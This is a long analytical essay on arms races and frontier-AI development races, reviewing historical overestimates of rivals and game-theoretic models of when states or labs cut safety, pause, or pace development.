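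A count of attacks can also understate the effect of time pressure. Debs and Monteiro argued that the threat of a preventive attack may persuade a government not to start a weapons programme at all, which would leave no attack or even a crisis to count. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include attacks that governments considered and rejected, but not programmes that were never started because of the threat. The data also depend on what governments have disclosed, and officials in an open society are more likely to leave a public record of an attack they decided against.

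So we can't calculate from the historical record how likely a declining state is to attack. The record does show that some governments have attacked for this reason, and that others with similar reasons have not.

### Racing against a rival that isn't there

In some cases, the time pressure was imaginary. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, describes several build-ups by states that greatly overestimated what their rivals were doing.

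| What one side feared | What its rival was actually doing |
|---|---|
| From 1939, American and émigré scientists feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb | Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942 |
| From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers | The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all |
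| In 1958, American intelligence predicted several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest | The Soviet Union had four in 1961, against about 40 American ones |
| In the 1970s, the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons | The United States had ended its programme after an announcement by Nixon in 1969 |

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. In August 1939, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilárd, Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support research on nuclear chain reactions. The United States later spent as much as 0.4 per cent of its national income in a single year on the Manhattan Project. But German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the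 workers and materials elsewhere.

Germany continued some nuclear research, and the Allies could not know how limited it was. In late 1942, British commandos tried to destroy a Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied this research. Allied aircraft bombed the plant in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944. All three attacks came after Germany had given up on a full-scale effort. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, more than two years later. By then the Manhattan Project had its own momentum, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States used the bombs on Japan that August.

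*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This is a guess, since the Cold War might soon have given the United States another reason to build them. The Soviet Union carried out its first test only four years after the American one, relying heavily on information that spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project. The project may therefore have helped the Soviet Union, a real rival, while the United States was racing Germany, which had dropped out.

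Fear of a "missile gap" followed the Soviet Union's test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and its launch of Sputnik that October. A month later, an official American study known as the Gaither Report warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. If the forecasts had been right, the Soviets might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a young colleague did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

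The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but his government had decided in 1958 not to build many of these early missiles. He meant the bluff to make the Soviet Union look strong, but it helped to persuade the United States to build missiles faster. In October 1961, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that the United States had seen through the bluff. The Soviet missile build-up that Americans had feared came several years later, after the United States had built its own missiles, so a state that arms itself because it overestimates a rival may help to cause the build-up it feared.

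A decision to race can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. Suppose a crash programme costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the rival is really racing. The programme is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 10 per cent, so a government that thinks the chance is 50 per cent should start. Intelligence that settled the question would save the government 5 on average, because it would need the programme only half the time. The saving would be larger if the programme would also provoke the rival or create other dangers.

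States also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, so the 1949 test surprised them. The biological weapons case is perhaps the most discouraging. The United States openly announced that it was giving up its programme, but the Soviet Union didn't believe it, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. If a state can't prove that it has stopped, its rival may keep racing.

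### The Cold War as a test of endurance

Having decided not to attack the Soviet Union, the United States had to outlast it. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan had argued that Soviet power had internal weaknesses that would undermine it, and that patient containment would give them time to do so. Containment was a bet that time favoured the United States, even while the Soviet nuclear arsenal was catching up.

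The economic side of the bet was sound. The Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, so matching the American military effort took about twice the share of national income, or more. By the 1980s, the CIA estimated Soviet defence spending at around 15 per cent of national income, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up.

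The side with the lower relative costs won, but not as the simplest war of attrition models predict. In those models, a weaker side that knows it will be outlasted quits at once, but the Soviet Union kept competing for more than forty years. One reason may be that Soviet leaders expected capitalism to fail first. Another is that a government with firm control over its population can carry a heavy burden for a long time. Low oil prices, nationalism in the Soviet republics and Gorbachev's reforms contributed to the collapse along with military spending, and historians disagree about their relative importance.

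The United States did not need to build at full speed to endure the arms race. It stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054. The Soviet Union overtook it within a few years and had about 1,600 by the mid-1970s. The United States was still competing, as it was fitting several warheads to each missile and had a strong submarine force. But it could accept falling behind in missile numbers, the most visible measure, because enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker.

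## If the technology endangers everyone, does racing still pay?

In the summer of 1942, physicists met secretly in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, calculated that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945 (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes another physicist, Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

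Compton was comparing two ways to lose. A rival could get the technology first and use it to dominate, or the technology could cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including the side that built it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in TIME that advanced AI itself may win an AI race, in which case rushing can be the losing move. That depends on how the two losses compare and how much a side reduces the danger by slowing down.

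### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety slows a team down. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 to 1.

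Suppose both teams know that A's capability is 0.3 higher than B's, and that enmity is 1, so each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing just under 0.2. B would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of winning safely, which it would prefer to letting A win. A therefore has to cut its own level to 0.3, where B can't overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether. A then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 per cent.

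Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the table, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's strength gains little by reducing safety. If it lowered its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 55 per cent, but its chance of winning safely would fall to 49 per cent. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are almost level will both cut safety close to zero.

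*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more teams and more enmity increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the example, adding a third team would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 33 per cent, even if no team had any information.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assume instead that a lead only improves the chance of winning. In their model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. They find that a race is usually less risky if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

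### When the side that is behind takes the risk

Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the Stafford model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can use it now or wait. A state that uses it now can choose its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can use it safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, where e is below 1, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster.

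Consider a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. If w is the chance that its inferior technology would win and d the chance that it would cause a disaster, the laggard does better to use it when

e × (w + d) > d.

If w is 40 per cent and d is 10 per cent, the laggard will gamble whenever e is above 0.2. If w is only 5 per cent, e has to be above 0.67. So a laggard is dangerous when it hates to lose and has a technology that might work. If it caught up, it would have reason to be more careful, because it could get the same performance at less risk and would have a fair chance of mastering the technology first. A laggard that is weak, or that could tolerate its rival's victory, waits to gamble until it has caught up, so in that case a close race is riskier. The leader may also move early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

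Making the technology safer doesn't always help, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If the most powerful version available to a state has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states use it immediately. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, they can both wait until the trailing state catches up, and then use a weaker version. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent may therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the risk, because both states are already using the powerful version.

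These results assume that waiting brings knowledge and that the knowledge makes the technology safer. The model's last stage, at which all danger disappears, matters less, since the results were largely similar when Stafford and colleagues removed it. States in the model can't drop out of the race or choose how hard to work. If they could drop out, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting around the point where the laggard was about to give up.

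### How a shared danger drops out of the decision

In Abraham and colleagues' race between two countries, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem once the shared danger c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone. But joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because if Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 suffers c whatever it does. With the payoffs from the first section and a danger of 100, Country 1 would get −94 by accelerating too and −96 by holding back, so it would still accelerate.

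This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change. Suppose instead that one accelerating country creates a danger of 1 and two create a danger of 4. If its rival accelerates, a country now gets 2 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it still gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. In equilibrium, one country can therefore accelerate while the other holds back, and the advantage goes to whichever first convinces the other that it won't slow down.

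*The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) finds the same problem in a preemption game in which the side that deploys AGI first takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the cost of a disaster to each side. Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the rival deploys first, a side gets no prize but faces the same danger, so its payoff is −(1 − π)D. Because the term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, a side prefers deploying first to coming second whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

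Suppose the prize is worth 40, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 200.

| Who deploys | Payoff to a side |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 |
| Its rival deploys first | −40 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let its rival do so. With these numbers, this holds for any prize worth between 12.5 and 62.5, the range Tan calls the suicide region. If the loss from a disaster were 400 instead of 200, the top of the range would rise to 112.5, but the sides would still start to race once the prize was worth 12.5. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race just by showing people how bad a disaster could be.

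Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose one side thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. It expects going first to reduce its losses from a disaster by 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. This reason becomes stronger the more it fears a disaster. Tan points out that heads of several AI companies have defended their haste in similar terms.

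The cancellation depends on what a side expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same risk. If the rival might not deploy at all, waiting avoids some of the danger. In the example, deploying is better only if the rival is more than 45 per cent likely to deploy if the side waits. Even if the rival will certainly deploy eventually, waiting is better if the rival's system would by then have more than a 91 per cent chance of being safe.

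The outcome also depends on who receives the prize and who bears the danger. If the side that comes second gets more than about 34 per cent of the prize, neither side in the example wants to go first. If a disaster would ruin only the side that caused it, that side would still get −18 by deploying, but its rival would lose nothing by waiting. Both would then hold back, whereas the same danger deters neither when it falls on everyone. Tan suggests making the developer bear an extra cost, such as legal liability or money held in escrow. In this example, the extra cost would have to be at least 110, and after a true catastrophe nobody could collect it unless the developer had paid in advance.

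### When restraint is in a state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are reasons not to race. ASI is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who want the United States to race for it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leap in capability needed for such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control would threaten the state that built it. Even an ASI that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

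Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would rather hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. They also give an example in which a state builds ASI despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

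In the same example, the United States would hold back if it thought China's chance of building was below 10 per cent. If the danger of losing control were 30 per cent, that threshold would rise to 30 per cent. Each side therefore needs less trust in the other to hold back when the danger is greater, but even a greater danger gives it no reason to hold back if the rival is certain to build.

If ASI arrived gradually, rivals could keep up, and both the reason to race and much of the danger would shrink. The argument also treats each state as a single decision-maker. But the officials who would control an ASI might gain from a concentration of power that harmed the rest of the country, so this danger may not deter them from racing.

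*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds the technology. If winning is worth W and a disaster does harm D, a side has no reason to break a mutual pause when the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it reaches 50 per cent only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. One commenter notes that leaders who expect AI to prolong their own lives might value winning more, which would raise the threshold.

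This formula leaves out the harm from losing to a rival, because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares the gamble with the status quo. That harm matters when the side expects its rival to race, and joint racing remains an equilibrium. As in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each side may be willing to stop only if the other does. The threshold would also differ if AGI were going to arrive anyway, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a side that held back could still lose.

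Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how great the danger must be to make a state pause alone. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A win by a state that races carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and a win by one that pauses carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and everyone loses C in a disaster. C can be any size, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In the main version of the model, a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. The table shows how large C must be before an equally capable state prefers to pause.

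| Version of the model | If the rival also pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If a disaster would be five times as bad as winning is good, each state in the winner-takes-all version will pause if the other does, but neither will pause alone. More uncertainty about the technology makes it easier to pause alone, because a state gains less from being faster.

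A state that is well ahead may pause even while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing, and C is 2. The laggard will race whatever the leader does. The leader does better by pausing, because it is still the more likely winner, at 62 per cent, and its own system carries no danger.

This result depends on the model's unusual definition of a pause, under which a state that pauses can still win the race and its ASI is completely safe if it does. If pausing left a 5 per cent chance of disaster and slowed a state correspondingly less, the winner-takes-all threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. The threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 6.3, because a careful state would give up less of its chance of winning. But if a state that paused had no chance of winning against one that raced, it would face the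 rival's 15 per cent danger whether it paused or raced. C would then cancel out, as D does in Tan's model, and no disaster would be bad enough to justify pausing alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite warnings from researchers, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This is only indirect evidence about C, because C in the model depends on the beliefs of the governments choosing whether to race.

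Governments and companies may also be racing by mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that everyone going fast doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag in a wooden horse before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because the others are hurrying.

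Grace's argument shows only that a rival's haste doesn't settle the question, not that slowing is better. The image of the Trojan horse also makes refusal look safer than it may be, because the hidden soldiers would attack only the city that let the horse in, while an uncontrolled AI might cause harm beyond the country that built it. A country that refused to build one would then be safe only if other countries also refused.

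## Can a developer afford to stop first?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said a pause agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, which examines why firms that would all like to stop might still keep going.

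The model has two firms that start with equally advanced technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development may also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends only on the leading firm's technology. The danger ends only when both firms have stopped, after which they keep earning from what they have built. If one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead.

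### When each firm can see the other stop

Suppose that each firm knows at once when the other stops. A firm that develops for another month increases all its later profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. If the month would add 3 per cent to its profits and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the firm does better to continue. If the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, it does better to stop. In general, a firm that is level with its rival at technology t will stop if

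m(t) ≤ h(t),

where m(t) is the proportional rate at which its own progress raises its profit and h(t) is the hazard rate. The firm's patience doesn't matter here, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

This calculation assumes the rival's technology is frozen, which is optimistic, since a real rival would also advance and take back some of the gain. Even so, neither firm goes beyond the point where the condition first holds. If one firm stops there, the other faces a frozen rival, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Continuing would earn it no more than it could earn against a frozen rival, which would not be enough to justify the risk.

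The last firm to stop also won't do so before the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. The last firm's rival is level with it or behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two firms won't stop together before that point either, because each would rather continue slightly longer and get ahead.

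In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress enlarges the prize and increases the firm's share of it. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology, and a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 per cent of it. When two firms are level, the gain in share adds another 0.5, so m is 0.8. If the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit, the stopping points are as follows.

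| Stopping point | Level of technology | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for both to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
| Frozen rival | 3.5 | 78% |

If the firms could bind themselves to a common date, they would choose the earliest of these, because their efforts to gain share from each other would cancel out. Without an agreement, they can end up at 3.5 in equilibrium. With perfect observation, the firms do not race for ever, but the chance of disaster in this example can still be 78 per cent.

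### Why each firm wants to stop second

A real firm may take months to find out that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of random length before the rival finds out. During that delay, the firm that has stopped loses profit to its rival, and the danger continues.

Their example uses a riskier technology. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a of 0.5 per period, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b of 0.25. The hazard rate h is 1, and the discount rate r is 0.1. Since h is greater than a, both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, as a multiple of its current profit per period.

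| Outcome | Average lag of 1 period | Average lag of 0.1 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it learns this | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| The firm stops, and the rival races until it learns this | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Both race for ever | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each firm would rather stop second than first, so the race becomes a war of attrition. With either lag in the table, stopping first is still much better than racing for ever. This changes only if the average lag is longer than

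(h − a + b) / (r·a),

which is 15 periods here. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium, though the firms may also have equilibria in which they stop.

Fifteen periods is a long lag, since at this hazard rate a disaster would arrive after one period on average. The firms can tolerate it because they have so much to lose by racing. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit falls to seven periods.

When firms learn of each other's actions quickly, neither waits long for the other to stop first. With an average lag of a tenth of a period, stopping second is worth about 0.6 more than stopping first. Each firm loses about 7.5 per period while both race, so this advantage would offset less than a tenth of a period of extra racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot beyond the frozen-rival point shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

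The size of the overshoot is less certain. If the average lag is a hundredth of a period, their formula guarantees only that the expected overshoot is below 0.18 periods, about 18 times the lag. The true figure may be much smaller, because the proof has to cover every possible equilibrium.

### When the rival may never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would race whatever the danger. Suppose each firm thinks the other is either an ordinary firm, which would stop once it knew its rival had, or one that never stops. We can call the chance it gives to the other being ordinary its trust.

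Ordinary firms can avoid disaster in two ways. They can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. With the figures from the last example and an average lag of two periods, stopping together requires trust of at least 8.7 per cent, and stopping first requires at least 17.4 per cent. This creates three zones: neither way works below 8.7 per cent, only stopping together can work between the two thresholds, and either can work from 17.4 per cent up.

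If trust is below 8.7 per cent, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing for ever, because neither firm will stop unless it expects the other to stop too. Above 17.4 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to race until it saw a stop would do better to stop first. Two ordinary firms might still both hold out for ever, but the chance of this has an upper limit, which is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is ordinary. At twice the threshold odds, the limit is one in four.

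Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 periods | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1.25 periods | 10.9% | 13% |
| 0.5 periods | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because an ordinary rival will follow sooner. But if the firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news means it loses less by waiting. Two firms with trust of 8.3 per cent can stop together if news takes four periods to arrive. If it takes two periods, the plan fails and neither firm is willing to stop first. If it takes half a period, each would rather stop first than race for ever.

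At these low thresholds, stopping becomes a firm's better choice, but disaster remains very likely. If each firm has an 8.3 per cent chance of being ordinary, both are ordinary less than 1 per cent of the time. In every other case at least one firm never stops, and disaster follows whatever the other does. Even if each firm had a 50 per cent chance of being ordinary, three pairs in four would contain a firm that never stops.

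A firm also needs more trust to stop first when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1 and the lag is two periods, it needs 38 per cent trust. Racing forever is then less disastrous, so the firm has less reason to risk trusting its rival.

### When firms can choose their speed

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. The safe level of technology rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is a hazard only when the leading firm is above that level, and it continues even if the firm pauses.

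As before, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate b. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(a − b), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss from its own. If only one firm slows, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)a. Slowing is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids outweighs the lost profit.

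In the paper's example, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, which gives three regions.

| Hazard rate from racing | In the example | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Race, but not pace permanently |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pace, but not race whatever the circumstances |

If the hazard changes as the firms get further ahead of safety, the relevant figure is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current technology and the safe level.

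Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 and the discount rate r is 3. Two tied firms at the safe level would each get 1/(r − g(a − b)), or 0.40, if both pace, and 1/(r − a + b + 0.9), or 0.345, if both race. Both firms prefer the pacing outcome, but either outcome is an equilibrium.

Suppose one firm is at the safe level and the other is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up in 0.2 periods. The leader's discount rate net of its profit growth during that time is r + b − ga, or 3. Those 0.2 periods are therefore worth (1 − e^−0.6)/3, or 0.150, to the leader, and whatever comes afterwards counts for e^−0.6, or 55 per cent, of its value.

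| What the leader does | What happens after the follower catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | The follower never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows | Both race | 0.340 |
| Slows | Both pace | 0.370 |

Slowing first leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off if the follower doesn't reciprocate, and about 7 per cent better off if it does. On these figures, the leader should slow first if it thinks the follower is more than 17 per cent likely to reciprocate. Racing remains an equilibrium because slowing first would be irrational against a rival that was certain to keep racing.

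Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as both have done so, and races forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The firms need no treaty, only a shared expectation that any breach will restart the race.

But the arrangement that is best for the firms is not always the safest. If the firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the middle region, they can sometimes do better by taking turns developing beyond the safe level than by pacing.

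### What moves the boundaries

A more dangerous technology favours pacing, for the same reason that it reduced the trust a firm needed to stop first. Faster safety research also favours pacing. If the hazard rate is constant, raising g from one half to three quarters halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. At a hazard rate of 0.9, always racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

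When the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also means that firms give up less by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, provided that the hazard doesn't rise faster the further ahead firms get. Racing can still be an equilibrium when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Patience also makes pacing more attractive when the hazard rises in this way, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

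If a rival's progress does a firm more damage (a higher b), the lower cutoff falls but the upper one stays the same. Stronger rivalry therefore makes an agreement to pace more valuable, but gives neither firm more reason to slow down alone.

### When the rival's progress is hidden

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Suppose an internal model takes L periods to reach the market, and that rivals can't see it and it doesn't affect profits or risk until then. A firm could accelerate in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responded. The rival could then race too, but couldn't catch up.

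With a constant hazard rate h, secretly racing in this way is worth

(1 − e^−kL)/k + e^−kL/(r − a + b + h),

where k = r − a + bg + h. This is a simpler form of Fudenberg and Koh's formula, and k is 2.4 in the example with a hazard rate of 0.9. If L is 0.3, secret racing is worth 0.38, less than the 0.40 from pacing. If L is 1, it is worth 0.41, so the threat to race no longer keeps the firms in line. The two are equal when L is about 0.61.

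The lag that firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh find that at a rate of 0.5 or less, firms can't sustain pacing if there is any lag, and at 0.6 they can tolerate a lag of only 0.09 periods. At 1 or above, they can sustain pacing however long the lag, because even a firm with a secret lead would do no better by racing.

They conclude that firms can gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their internal progress, since this shortens the lag. Greater transparency never undermines pacing in their model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could stop firms from coordinating. Their model has no firms that race regardless, so no firm needs to wait for proof of a rival's good faith.

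### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume that the firms agree on the hazard. In the example with a frozen-rival point of 3.5, suppose one firm thinks the danger is half as great as the other does. If the more worried firm stops at 3.5, the other will continue alone to about 4.4. If the worried firm is right about the danger, this raises the total chance of disaster from 78 to 91 per cent. A rival that sincerely sees less danger may therefore look to the worried firm much like one that will never stop.

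The second model also assumes that safety research moves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Pacing would benefit the firms less if more capable AI systems helped with that research, since slowing down would then delay it, but would benefit them more if slowing down freed computing power for safety work.

Assuming that a stop is permanent may overstate what a firm loses by stopping first. A firm that can resume development loses only the ground it gave up while waiting for a response. But its rival has less reason to trust a stop that the firm can reverse. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts out of the first paper. In the second, the ability to resume makes the threat against cheating possible.

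In both models, firms cannot attack their rivals. This assumption is reasonable for most companies, but the papers suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China. A state could use force against a rival that refused to stop, which might make stopping first less risky. It might also attack because it was falling behind, as in the models of preventive war.

The argument for the frozen-rival limit extends to more than two firms if they can all see each other stop. If detection is slow or trust is low, additional firms would probably make coordination harder, because the danger remains if even one firm refuses to stop.

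*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the main scenario, racing labs get through this transition in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one lab slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

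These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race at that speed. The labs also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival that slows down or punish one that cheats. The model may therefore understate what one lab could achieve by going first.

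Real firms are also rarely equal. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the leader's progress adds to the danger, so a follower can safely race until it catches up. A leader that paces therefore loses its entire lead. In the example with a constant hazard rate of 0.9, a leader at the safe level will give up a lead of up to about 0.29 units, where it earns 2.4 times as much as the follower. With a larger lead, it does better by racing forever, even if the follower would have paced after catching up.

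## How much ground does an AI developer lose by slowing?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down loses its whole lead if its rival continues at full speed. Some American officials expect the same in the race with China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

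Sacks's argument holds if China would advance just as fast whatever American companies did. If Chinese labs get part of their progress from American ones, American companies that slow down for a month would lose less than a month of their lead.

### How far ahead are American models?

A lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe this until the follower gets there, so most published estimates instead measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now.

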